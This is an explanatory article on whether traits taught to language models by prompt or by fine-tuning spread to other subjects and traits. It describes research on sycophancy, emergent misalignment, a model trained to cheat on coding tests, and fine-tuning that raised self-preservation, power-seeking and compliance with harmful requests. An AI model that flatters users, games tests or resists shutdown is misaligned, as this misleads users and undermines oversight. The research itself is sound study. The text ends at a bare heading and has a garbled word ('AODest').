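# How far a narrowly taught trait spreads in language models: demonstrations in the prompt compared with training

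## Two ways to give a language model a trait

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models, and the people who build and use them partly choose their traits, such as how warm they sound, how readily they agree, and what character they present. They can put instructions or examples in the prompt, which is the text the model receives, or they can train the model further so that it behaves differently without instructions. Either method usually works on the kind of material used to teach the trait, but the effect on other material is harder to predict. A trait that a developer teaches on one narrow subject often appears on other subjects, and sometimes the model changes in ways the developer didn't intend.

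### The prompt route

The program contains a neural network, which is made up of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. Even a small research model has several billion weights. An activation is a number that a unit produces while the model processes a text. Activations vary with the input, while the weights stay the same until somebody trains the model again.

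The context window is all the text a model can use when it writes a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, compares it to working memory. It includes every message so far and any attached documents. Its size is measured in tokens, the words and word fragments into which the software cuts text. Most current Claude models have room for a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. In December 2026, Subquadratic, a smaller company, announced a model with room for four million in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model*.

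The system prompt and demonstrations are the two kinds of text in the context window that matter most for teaching a trait. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation, usually written by the company running the product. A demonstration is an example exchange that shows the wanted behavior. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model adapts to such text without any change to its weights. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for adaptation to both instructions and demonstrations. The "memory" feature of many chatbots also adds text to the window and leaves the weights unchanged. As Anthropic describes it, the model writes a note in one conversation and the software inserts that note at the start of the next.

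### The training route

A developer first pre-trains a model on an immense body of text, which gives it general knowledge of language and the world, and then refines it. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of a model that already works. In supervised fine-tuning the model imitates example answers. Given a question $x$ and an example answer made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, the training algorithm lowers the quantity

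$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model gives to each next token. Lowering $L$ makes the example answer more probable. The algorithm works out which small change to each weight would help, makes the change, and goes on to the next batch of examples.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs fewer. It keeps an original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds nearly 17 million numbers. With a rank of 32 (the number of columns in $B$), $B$ and $A$ together hold about 262,000, or 1.6 percent as many.

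Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's use of a process in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely. The rating may reflect correctness, safety or whether users clicked a thumbs-up. A model can therefore pick up a trait that tends to earn higher ratings, even if nobody wrote an example of it.

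### Traits, facts and skills

A trait is a describable pattern of behavior that can show in many tasks. Examples of traits are warmth, flattery, a persona or a stance on some question of value. Researchers use different terms for these patterns. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, use "persona" for any consistent pattern of behavior that a few words can describe, and they study two, giving unsafe advice and being sycophantic. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, use "propensity" for a stable disposition, and include power-seeking and self-preservation. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) defines sycophancy, the usual technical word for flattery and undue agreement, as a tendency to side with the user's stated or implied views when a neutral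 or objective answer was available.

People also teach models facts and skills by both routes, but the results may not carry over to traits. The prompt's advantage is clearer with facts. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities, each starting with the name, and then asked it to pick the name that fitted a description. The model answered almost perfectly with the whole dataset in the context. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, it scored close to zero, which is below chance, because it always chose names that had served as targets in training. The gap varied in their other tests, and a smaller version of the model sometimes did worse from the context than after fine-tuning.

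Results for skills are more mixed. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on formal languages, which are sets of strings that obey an artificial grammar. It finds that fine-tuning works better when the test strings come from the same language as the examples. Lampinen and colleagues found the reverse in a preliminary experiment on an invented mathematical procedure, but they tested combinations of rules that the examples had left out.

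These findings about facts don't settle how far a trained trait spreads. Researchers can test a fact by asking for it and checking whether the answer is right, whereas flattery appears in answers to questions about other things. A model that learns "A is B" but can't infer "B is A" might therefore still use a trained tone in everything it writes.

### Eight flattering replies

Suppose a developer writes eight short exchanges. In each, a user describes a business plan with an obvious flaw (a bakery with no money for rent, a ski school in a county without snow), and the reply calls the plan brilliant and success nearly certain. Real teaching examples are nearly as blatant. In one exchange from the data that Mukherjee and colleagues used, a user thinks the way to answer a competitor's cease-and-desist letter is to send the competitor all of the company's confidential information. The reply begins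 "You are absolutely right" and recommends adding internal memos.

On the prompt route, the developer pastes the eight exchanges in front of a ninth user's message. The model processes the whole text together, so its activations for the ninth message depend partly on the exchanges. If the ninth user also has a business plan, the model is likely to praise it. If the developer removes the exchanges, the model answers as it did before. The developer could also use the prompt to describe the trait instead of demonstrating it, by asking for enthusiasm about users' plans in a single line of the system prompt.

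On the training route, the developer uses the same eight exchanges as data for supervised fine-tuning. In one or more passes over them, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make each flattering reply a more probable answer to its plan. The model then receives the ninth message without the exchanges, so if it flatters the sender, it does so because its weights have changed. Suppose the original model gives answer $y$ to message $x$ with probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. The prompt route changes this probability to $p_\theta(y \mid D, x)$, where $D$ is the eight exchanges, and training changes it to $p_{\theta'}(y \mid x)$, where $\theta'$ is the new set of weights.

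Eight examples is an ordinary number for a prompt but a very small one for training. Hunter and colleagues put eight demonstrations in the prompt but fine-tuned on fifty, and the standard training set of Mukherjee and colleagues had 2,048. The dose is the amount of teaching, which can mean the number of examples, the number of training passes over them, or the strength of an instruction. The same dose can affect different models quite differently. Hunter and colleagues made a single pass over the fifty examples for two 9-billion-parameter Qwen models, but made three for Nvidia's larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B because one pass had no measurable effect. Researchers have no rule for converting demonstrations in a prompt into an equivalent number of training examples, so they have to check how much each route raised the taught trait itself (its on-target effect) before they compare its other effects.

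It is also unclear which trait the eight replies teach. They fit "flatter people", but they fit "praise business plans", "never mention money", and "be cheerful and brief" equally well. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own, much more carefully filtered examples, which never display one trait alone because a reply in natural language carries cues about many behaviors.

### Where the flattery might go

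The flattery is least surprising in answers about other business plans. This is in-domain spread, or spread to new questions on the same subject, and without it the teaching has failed. Out-of-domain spread means that the model also flatters people about subjects unrelated to business. Spillover is a change in a different trait. For example, a model taught to flatter might also become more careless about risk or more eager to claim abilities it lacks.

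New subjects offer flattery plenty of room. Three later tasks will serve as examples:

- A programmer asks for a code review, and the model praises a function that has a bug in it.
- A patient describes a symptom along with a home-made diagnosis, and the model endorses the diagnosis.
- A user mentions a political opinion and asks for the model's, which turns out to be the same.

Researchers already test for behavior close to each of these. The test closest to code review, in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), measures how positive a model's feedback is on mathematics, arguments and poems. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) covers medicine with 500 health questions. The model answers, a rebuttal challenges the answer, and a judge checks whether the model gave way. The same paper measures how often models mirror a user's stated opinions. It also uses posts from an internet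 forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, which makes it easy to see when a model sides with the poster anyway.

Sycophancy can spread almost completely to new subjects. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to be sycophantic about legal advice, the models became sycophantic about financial, security and sports advice at roughly the same rate. The researchers suspect that sycophancy generalizes more easily than the other trait they trained, unsafe advice. But all of their subjects were kinds of advice, and a legal question is closer to an investment question than to a code review or a poem.

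These definitions don't always clearly separate a new subject from a different trait. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used training data in which a user always proposes a correct solution to a mathematics problem and the model praises the user before solving it. They then measured how often the model confirmed wrong solutions. An increase in false confirmation could be described as one trait, sycophancy, reaching new questions, or as spillover from praise to a separate habit. Both readings are defensible, so studies that classify the behaviors differently can report different amounts of spread from similar results.

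### What separates the routes

A prompt affects a model only while it is in the context, and people can read it. A change to the weights affects how the model processes every later input, and nobody can read it the way they read a prompt. Anyone who holds the model can see the weights, but these numbers aren't labeled with traits such as flattery, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as still poorly understood. People can read the training examples, but there is no written record of what the model learned from them.

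A change made by training takes part in every computation, but it does not necessarily alter every answer. Zhao and colleagues found that behavior trained under one system prompt sometimes appeared under many others and sometimes appeared only under the original. Companies often keep their system prompts private, so the people a prompt affects cannot always read it. Even those who can read it may not know how the model will respond.

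An episode at OpenAI in 2025 shows the difference in practice. On April 25, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. By OpenAI's account, staff changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, which quickly reduced much of the effect. To remove the cause, they had to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

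Outsiders could also examine the prompt more easily than the training. An OpenAI employee at first attributed the model's flattery to a system message with unintended effects. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) obtained leaked copies of the old and new system prompts and published a line-by-line comparison, showing that the old one had told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference. Days later OpenAI instead said that several changes to training, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had probably combined to weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check. The rollback fits this explanation better than the first, but outsiders had no text to check it against, and OpenAI called it an early assessment.

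A trait can spread far without surprising anyone. Flattery that reaches every kind of advice has spread far, but anyone who has seen this happen once can predict it the next time. AODest shift in a trait that nobody was watching, however, may surprise everyone. Comparing prompting with training therefore involves two questions: which carries a trait further from the narrow material that taught it, and which produces more unexpected carryover?

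## Measuring how far a trait spreads

Researchers measure how far a trait has spread by asking a model the same set of questions before and after teaching it the trait. A second language model, called a judge, grades the answers because there are often thousands of them. There is no standard formula for converting the grades into an amount of spread, and three studies from October and November 2026 each use a different one. One measures how much an untaught trait changes, another measures how often the taught trait appears on new subjects, and the third measures whether the taught trait persists when the system prompt changes.

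### Spillover into other traits

The judge that Hunter and colleagues use scores each answer from 0 to 100 for a given trait. They convert a score $s$ to log-odds,

$$\ell(s) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad q = \frac{s+0.5}{101},$$

which stretches the two ends of the scale, so a rise from 89 to 99 counts about five times as much as a rise from 50 to 60. The added half point keeps the result finite when the score is 0 or 100. For a model $X$ and a trait $B$, they average the log-odds over all the test questions and divide by a standard deviation, $\sigma_B$, to get a standardized score $Z_B(X)$. If $M$ is the original model and $M_A$ is the same model after someone has taught it trait $A$, the spillover is

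$$S(A \to B) = Z_B(M_A) - Z_B(M).$$

Putting $A$ in place of $B$ gives the on-target effect.

Suppose the eight flattering replies about business plans also make a model more likely to recommend risks. Every answer scores 20 for risk-taking before the teaching and 35 afterward, so the log-odds rise from −1.37 to −0.61. If $\sigma$ is 1.5 (an invented value), the spillover is about 0.5. The flattery score rises from 10 to 70, so its log-odds rise from −2.15 to 0.84. With the same $\sigma$, the on-target effect is about 2. The spillover is therefore a quarter of the on-target effect. This is close to the median of 0.27 that Hunter and colleagues found when they averaged the size of the spillover over all the untaught traits.

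That average ignores the direction of each change, so random variation in a trait that the teaching didn't affect still adds to it. Hunter and colleagues calculate $\sigma_B$ separately for each teaching method, from the original model and all the versions taught by that method, so a spillover of 0.5 from prompting may reflect a different change in the judge's scores than 0.5 from training. Dividing by the on-target effect reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

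### The line between old and new subjects

Mukherjee and colleagues follow a single trait from one subject to another. They borrowed their method from research on image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the accuracy of image classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of pictures rose in a straight line with their accuracy on familiar ones, across a wide range of models. Mukherjee and colleagues replace accuracy with the share of answers that show a trait. If this share is $p_{\text{in}}$ on the subject used for training and $p_{\text{out}}$ on another subject, the line is

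$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transform, which converts a proportion to a position on the bell curve: 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 98 percent becomes 2. The slope $\beta$ is how fast the trait increases on the new subject as it increases on the old one, and $\alpha$ is the intercept. The probit of 0 or 100 percent is infinite, so the researchers count $k$ trait-showing answers out of $n$ as a rate of $(k+0.5)/(n+1)$. If none of 256 answers shows the trait, the corrected rate is 0.2 percent and its probit is −2.89.

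The researchers fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, two from Qwen and one each from Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba. For the unsafe persona, the training data gave dangerous advice about either medicine or extreme sports, and the tests also covered cooking, cybersecurity, home repair and social advice. For sycophancy, the training questions were legal or medical, and the tests also covered finance, security and sports. The researchers varied the training settings to get many points for each line, especially the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. It ranged from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$.

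The main analysis covered 14 pairs of subjects, ten for unsafe advice and four for sycophancy. For each pair, a single line through the results of all five models accounted for at least 90 percent of the variation in the transformed out-of-domain rates ($R^2 \geq 0.9$). Most training settings moved a model along its line and left the slope almost unchanged. In Qwen2.5-14B, for instance, replacing full fine-tuning with LoRA changed the slope by at most 0.13. Gentler training therefore reduces spread mainly because the model learns less of the trait.

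Predicting a new model is harder. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, $R^2$ was negative, meaning that the line predicted worse than the fifth model's own average would have. One poorly predicted case was OLMo-3-7B, whose slope for medical advice after training on extreme sports was 0.16, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. However, the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both personas. The lower $R^2$ for unsafe advice may be partly because its rates vary less, since $R^2$ compares the errors with that variation.

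Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers of the network the researchers trained, so its lines are near $y = x$. For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers gave a shallower slope than training only the first three in all ten pairs of subjects. For the pair from medical advice to home repair, the slope was 0.37 with the last three layers and 0.63 with the first three.

The table converts these slopes into percentages. The intercept of −0.5 for both unsafe lines is illustrative, not measured.

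| In-domain rate | New subject, first three layers trained (slope 0.63) | New subject, last three layers trained (slope 0.37) | New subject, if $y = x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13% | 19% | 16% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% | 50% |
| 84% | 55% | 45% | 84% |
| 98% | 78% | 59% | 98% |

When two methods have equal intercepts, the one with the shallower slope spreads a trait less only if the in-domain rate is above 50 percent, so comparing slopes is not enough to tell which method spreads it less. Mukherjee and colleagues compared spread directly by pairing runs whose in-domain rates differed by no more than two percentage points. Training the last layers lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of 2 points across all 1,450 comparisons, but by a median of 28 points where both runs had in-domain rates of at least 50 percent.

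The effect of depth doesn't seem to come from the judge, because it also appeared when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and scored its responses against reference answers. The cause is unclear. When they added an "unsafe" direction to the model's activations without changing its weights, adding it at the middle layers produced the most unsafe advice, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth.

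The relationship also may not be a straight line. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that it stays curved after a probit transform when the data contain spurious correlations, which are cues that happen to go with the right answer in one dataset but not in another. Examples of a trait can easily contain such cues. The eight flattering replies, for instance, are short.

### Narrowness across system prompts

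The score that Zhao and colleagues use keeps the questions the same and changes the system prompt. They train a model to show a behavior under one system prompt, $s_{\text{tr}}$, and then test it under that prompt and many others. If $B(s)$ is the rate of the behavior under prompt $s$, the narrowness of what the model learned is

$$\Delta = B(s_{\text{tr}}) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} B(s),$$

where $S$ is the set of other prompts. They leave out any prompt that explicitly asks for the behavior, because a model that obeys such a prompt may only be following instructions.

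For example, after Qwen3-4B was trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant.", it did so in 56.0 percent of answers under that prompt and in 39.4 percent on average under other prompts, a narrowness of 16.6 points. When the same model was trained to cheat on coding tests, it cheated at a rate of 69.0 percent under the training prompt and 69.5 percent on average under the others. The narrowness was −0.5 points, so the cheating was no more common under the training prompt than under the others on average.

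Zhao and colleagues point out that a low score means broad spread only if the model learned the behavior. A model that shows the behavior 3 percent of the time on every kind of prompt would have a narrowness of 0. Subtracting the rates can also hide large differences between behaviors the model did learn. A behavior that drops from 90 to 70 percent when the prompt changes scores 20, and so does one that drops from 20 percent to 0, although only the first carries over to the new prompt.

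This measure suits training better than prompting, because a prompted trait disappears when the prompt is removed, no matter how far it had spread.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

If a model fine-tuned to flatter business owners also flatters programmers more often than a prompted model does, researchers should check that the two models flatter business owners equally often before attributing the difference to fine-tuning. Hunter and colleagues found that spillover tends to grow with the on-target effect, so the method that teaches the trait more strongly will probably also spread it further. They excluded runs that moved the taught trait by less than 0.2 standardized units, but the remaining runs can still differ in how strongly they taught it. Pairing runs with similar in-domain rates, as Mukherjee and colleagues did for layers, would reduce that difference.

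The amount of data also matters. Earlier work suggested that models generalize better to unfamiliar material from examples in the prompt than from fine-tuning. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, repeated the comparison with the same models, model sizes and numbers of examples, and found that the two methods generalized similarly. Lampinen and colleagues also used the same data for both methods, but they taught facts and found that prompting often did better. Neither study was about traits, but together they show that the result can depend heavily on the set-up and the material.

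It is hard to match both the dose and the on-target effect, because eight examples are plenty for a prompt but very few for training. To measure how far a trait spreads, it makes more sense to match the on-target effect and report the dose. Better still, a researcher could vary the number of demonstrations and the amount of training and plot a line for each method, as Mukherjee and colleagues did for training alone.

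Both models also need the same test questions, and enough of them to catch differences that a small test can miss. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behavior that follows training on narrowly harmful data. Many earlier studies measured it with eight open-ended questions and one overall rate. Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, from sycophancy to deception, and removed any item on the same subject as the training data. When two fine-tuned models had identical rates on the old questions, they typically differed by 0.28 on the behavior where the gap was largest, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. Resampling the test items produced differences of only about 0.07. Averaged over eight models, training on insecure code scored zero on the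 old questions but raised discrimination by 0.18.

Researchers also have to choose which prompt to use during the test. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and it accepted all of them with no system prompt but only 26 percent with a prompt that told it to refuse. The original model accepted 76 percent when told to accept them. The most natural comparison is between the fine-tuned model with no special prompt and the original model with the demonstrations in its prompt. Testing the fine-tuned model with the same demonstrations would also show whether the effects of training and demonstrations add together.

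Fine-tuning itself causes some changes unrelated to the trait. To measure them, Hunter and colleagues also trained models on data designed to teach no trait. In one model, this training shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover did. For most of their datasets, Domingues and colleagues used a closer control, keeping the training questions but replacing the harmful answers with good ones. These control models showed almost no increase in bad behavior. The equivalent for prompting would be eight exchanges about business plans with honest replies. Without this control, a researcher can't tell whether the flattery changed the model's other answers or any eight exchanges about business would have done so.

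A trait that is already common has little room to rise. Domingues and colleagues therefore divide the increase in a rate, from $r$ to $r'$, by the room above the starting point:

$$\frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) divides an increase in a trait's rate by $1 - r$, where $r$ is the starting rate, because that is how far the rate can rise. A rise from 20 to 60 percent and a rise from 80 to 90 percent therefore both score 0.5. This matters for deception, which the paper's untrained models already showed in 46 to 70 percent of answers. The paper divides decreases by $r$ instead, since that is how far the rate can fall, which keeps the score between −1 and 1.

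Finally, the judge makes mistakes, which make small amounts of spillover the hardest to trust. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies harmful examples in the prompt, checked its judge against human raters. The judge caught 85.1 percent of the harmful answers and correctly passed 98.9 percent of the others. If 30 percent of a model's answers are harmful, such a judge will flag about 26 percent, a tolerable error. If only 1 percent are harmful, it will flag about 2 percent, and more than half of the flagged answers will be harmless.

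Different judges, or different instructions to a judge, can produce very different results for the same answers. Mukherjee and colleagues graded about 547,000 answers with two sets of instructions. They classed 25.4 percent as unsafe using their own instructions, and 4.3 percent as misaligned using an older set from research on emergent misalignment. The straight lines still appeared with both sets. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), two judges scored the same answers at averages of 3.23 and 4.37 out of 10 but ranked them similarly, with a correlation of 0.60. Comparing prompting and training within one study is therefore safer than taking a prompting rate from one paper and a training rate from another.

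### Three meanings of "surprising"

How different two traits sound is a poor guide to how far apart they are in a model. Liu and colleagues trained four models on one value at a time, using 49 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and measured the effect on 66 values. The similarity of two values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with how far training on one spread to the other. When they instead compared the models' activations for answers that did and didn't follow each value, the best methods reached 0.45. Two traits that sound unrelated may therefore be close together inside the model, so spread between them may seem surprising only because of their names.

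Carryover can also be surprising because nobody forecast it. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. Language models aren't much better at such forecasts. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked them whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a given kind of misbehavior. An increase counted only if it was larger than the drift that harmless training causes in the same model. The researchers scored forecasts by how often a case where the misbehavior rose got a higher probability than a case where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models forecasting their own behavior did worse than chance. The researchers also built a system that combines an AI's reading of the dataset with records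 of earlier training runs, and it scored 0.80. Whether a result is surprising in this sense therefore depends on who is forecasting and what they have seen before.

A third meaning of "surprising" is simply "unwanted." Some unwanted carryover is easy to predict, such as the even spread of sycophancy. A change can also be unforeseen but harmless, for instance if a flattering model started writing shorter paragraphs.

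Whether prompting or training produces more unexpected carryover is mainly a question about forecasts, because how remote the carryover is depends on how one measures distance, and whether it is unwanted depends on the developer's aims. But the forecasters in the studies by Chen and colleagues and Hunter and colleagues were predicting the effects of fine-tuning. Their mistakes show that the effects of training are hard to predict, but not whether those of prompting are any easier. Testing that would require asking the same forecasters about both methods before running the experiments.

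## A study that teaches the same traits by prompt and by training

Most studies of spread teach traits either by prompt or by training, but not both. In October 2026, Hunter and colleagues used both methods on the same 24 traits and measured the effects on traits they hadn't taught. For a given rise in the taught trait, prompts and training caused similar amounts of spillover. The methods differed more in which other traits they changed, and fine-tuning also changed the models in ways that had little to do with the examples.

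### Twenty-four traits and four methods

The traits include agreeableness, cooperation, care for animals, sycophancy, narcissism, spitefulness and power-seeking, as well as claiming to be sentient and claiming to be superintelligent. Each question had two reference answers, one that showed the trait strongly and one that hardly showed it. The researchers scored every reference answer on all the other traits and replaced questions whose two answers differed clearly on more than one other trait. They ended up with 50 training questions for each trait and 3,683 test questions in total.

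To teach the traits by prompt, the researchers used either a system prompt that asked for the trait or eight demonstrations. For training, they used either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers the same question several times and learns from how the answers compare. The reward was a judge's score for the trait.

The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B (a small assistant), Qwen3.5-9B-Base (the same model before its training as an assistant), and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They used all four methods only on Qwen3.5-9B. A base model has no system prompt, and they didn't try demonstrations on Nemotron.

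| Method | Teaching for each trait | Models | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | One written instruction | Qwen3.5-9B, Nemotron | 2 of 48 |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 8 exchanges | Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 8 of 48 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50 example answers | All three | 10 of 72 |
| Reinforcement learning | Up to 15 steps, with 80 scored answers in each | All three | 4 of 72 |

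The researchers left 24 failed runs, a tenth of the total, out of the spillover results. These runs barely changed the trait they were meant to teach. On Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning failed to make the model more agreeable, more neurotic, more honest and humble, or more caring toward users or animals. A system prompt raised all five traits, so the model was not already at its limit on them.

### Similar amounts of spillover

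The median ratio of 0.27 between spillover and on-target effect comes from 237 successful runs, including 21 extra ones that trained models to show less of a trait. When Hunter and colleagues looked at each method, each kind of model and each direction of change separately, the ratio was always between 0.20 and 0.31. They don't give a figure for each method, so the paper doesn't show whether prompting or training has the higher ratio. But the range is narrow. If a system prompt or a fine-tuning run raises flattery by 2 units, it will typically move the untaught traits by an average of about 0.4 to 0.6 units. Spillover also tended to grow with the on-target effect within every method.

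### Different patterns of side effects

Two methods can cause the same amount of spillover and still affect different traits. To compare the patterns, the researchers ranked every pair of a taught and an untaught trait by spillover, once for each method. They then calculated Spearman's ρ, a correlation between the two rankings that is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The best predictor of a model's spillover from fine-tuning was the spillover from fine-tuning other models on the same data (ρ = 0.71). Spillover from system prompts on the same model had a correlation of 0.58, which accounts for about a third of the variation in the ranks. A developer can therefore get a rough idea of what fine-tuning might disturb by first testing the trait in a system prompt, which takes very little compute, but many of the side effects will still be unexpected.

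Demonstrations predicted fine-tuning spillover well on the base model (0.67) but poorly on the assistant made from it (0.16). The poor result is odd because the eight demonstrations came from the same 50 examples that the researchers used for fine-tuning, while the system prompts contained none of them and still predicted better. Demonstrations may have predicted poorly because they had a weak effect on the assistant. They failed to teach it 6 of the 24 traits, compared with 2 on the base model, and when spillover is small, chance can easily change the ranking. The assistant may also be less likely than a base model to continue a pattern that conflicts with its default persona. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

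The two training methods didn't produce especially similar spillover either. Spillover from reinforcement learning predicted spillover from fine-tuning at only 0.42, less well than system prompts did, and system prompts predicted spillover from reinforcement learning at 0.52. These figures cover slightly different sets of models, so their order may not be reliable. But they don't suggest that all training produces one pattern of side effects and all prompting another. Hunter and colleagues also show the four full grids of spillover for Qwen3.5-9B side by side, as colored charts with a row for each taught trait and a column for each measured one.

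System prompts produced the least surprising spillover, if surprising means hard to forecast. Spillover on one model predicted spillover on another at 0.83 for system prompts, 0.71 for fine-tuning, 0.63 for reinforcement learning and 0.54 for demonstrations. However, the system prompt figure compares only two assistants, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron, while the fine-tuning figure also includes the base model.

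Other models may not agree so well. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) describes persona prompts given to GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.2. Its measure, similar to the ratio above, divides the change in each untargeted personality trait by the change in the targeted one. It compares the results with how these traits correlate in 25,914 people. With prompts for a low level of a trait, the other traits changed in roughly the direction expected from the human data in all three models. This was no longer true with prompts for a high level, and the pattern differed from model to model.

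### Drift

Some of the spillover from fine-tuning doesn't depend on which trait is taught. Hunter and colleagues call this part drift and estimate it from the other training runs. To forecast what flattery training will do to risk-taking, for example, they average the change in risk-taking across the runs that taught other traits. These forecasts use no information about the taught trait, yet across all pairs they predicted fine-tuning spillover as well as system prompts that asked for that trait did (0.58).

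Drift on Qwen3.5-9B was large for some traits. On average, fine-tuning on other traits lowered the model's care for the user by 0.99 units, raised its tendency to claim sentience by 0.72 and raised its compliance with harmful requests by 0.56. These shifts might come from fine-tuning itself or from something the trait datasets have in common. Three Qwen3.5-9B control models, trained on data meant to teach no trait, shifted in the same directions but less far. On average, their care for the user fell by 0.34, and their tendency to claim sentience and compliance with harmful requests each rose by 0.15. Across all the traits and models, the shifts from neutral training correlated with drift at 0.46. So fine-tuning on almost anything seems to cause part of the drift. The rest may come from features of the trait datasets, such as answers that all display a strong character.

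Qwen3.5-9B drifted toward its own base model. The correlation between its drift and the difference between the two models was 0.88, and it was still 0.72 after the researchers allowed for scores moving toward the middle of the scale. The drift may occur because fine-tuning undoes some of the training that made the model an assistant. This could also explain why 50 examples of caring answers failed to make the model more caring, since they had to outweigh a drift toward less caring ones.

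The examples can also carry habits of the model that wrote them. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary answers from three other models. For two of them, Llama's traits moved toward those of the model that wrote the answers, with a correlation of 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini. For the third, a Nemotron model, the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance. In the main study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the example answers, so some of the measured spillover may be a shift toward Claude's habits. The demonstrations in the prompt have the same problem, but a system prompt avoids it because it contains no example answers.

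The researchers ran the neutral control only for training, so it is hard to say how much of the drift is special to fine-tuning.

### Harmless traits that raise worrying ones

The study's most practical results concern fine-tuning on traits that a developer might reasonably want. The researchers looked for cases where this raised a worrying trait in all three models, and averaged the effect over the models:

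| Trait taught by fine-tuning | Worrying trait that rose | Average rise |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | 1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.84 |
| Willingness to take risks | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | 0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | 0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | 0.56 |

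Some of these links make sense in hindsight. A model that describes itself as a conscious being might well object to being switched off, and a cooperative model might go along with a bad request. But cooperation training also made the models less agreeable and less caring toward users, which is harder to explain.

The effects include drift, because the researchers compare each trained model with the original. In Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning on other traits raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 on average, so cooperation probably accounts for only part of the 0.84. Users would get the more compliant model whatever the cause, but a developer who wants to know whether cooperation is a particularly risky trait to teach would need to subtract the drift first.

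With fine-tuning, the effect of trait A on trait B predicted the effect of B on A at only 0.18, compared with 0.56 for reinforcement learning. A developer who fine-tunes a test model to be spiteful and sees which desirable traits change therefore learns little about which of those traits would affect spite if they were trained instead.

The researchers also looked for groups of traits that rise and fall together. They subtracted each method's average shift, then pooled the prompted and trained versions of each model. Three groups appeared in all three models. Sycophancy was grouped with narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking and power-seeking, while agreeableness and care for the user were in a separate group with their opposites, such as punitiveness. These results suggest that a developer who pastes eight flattering replies into a prompt is more likely to get a more boastful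 and reckless assistant than a kinder one.

### Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5

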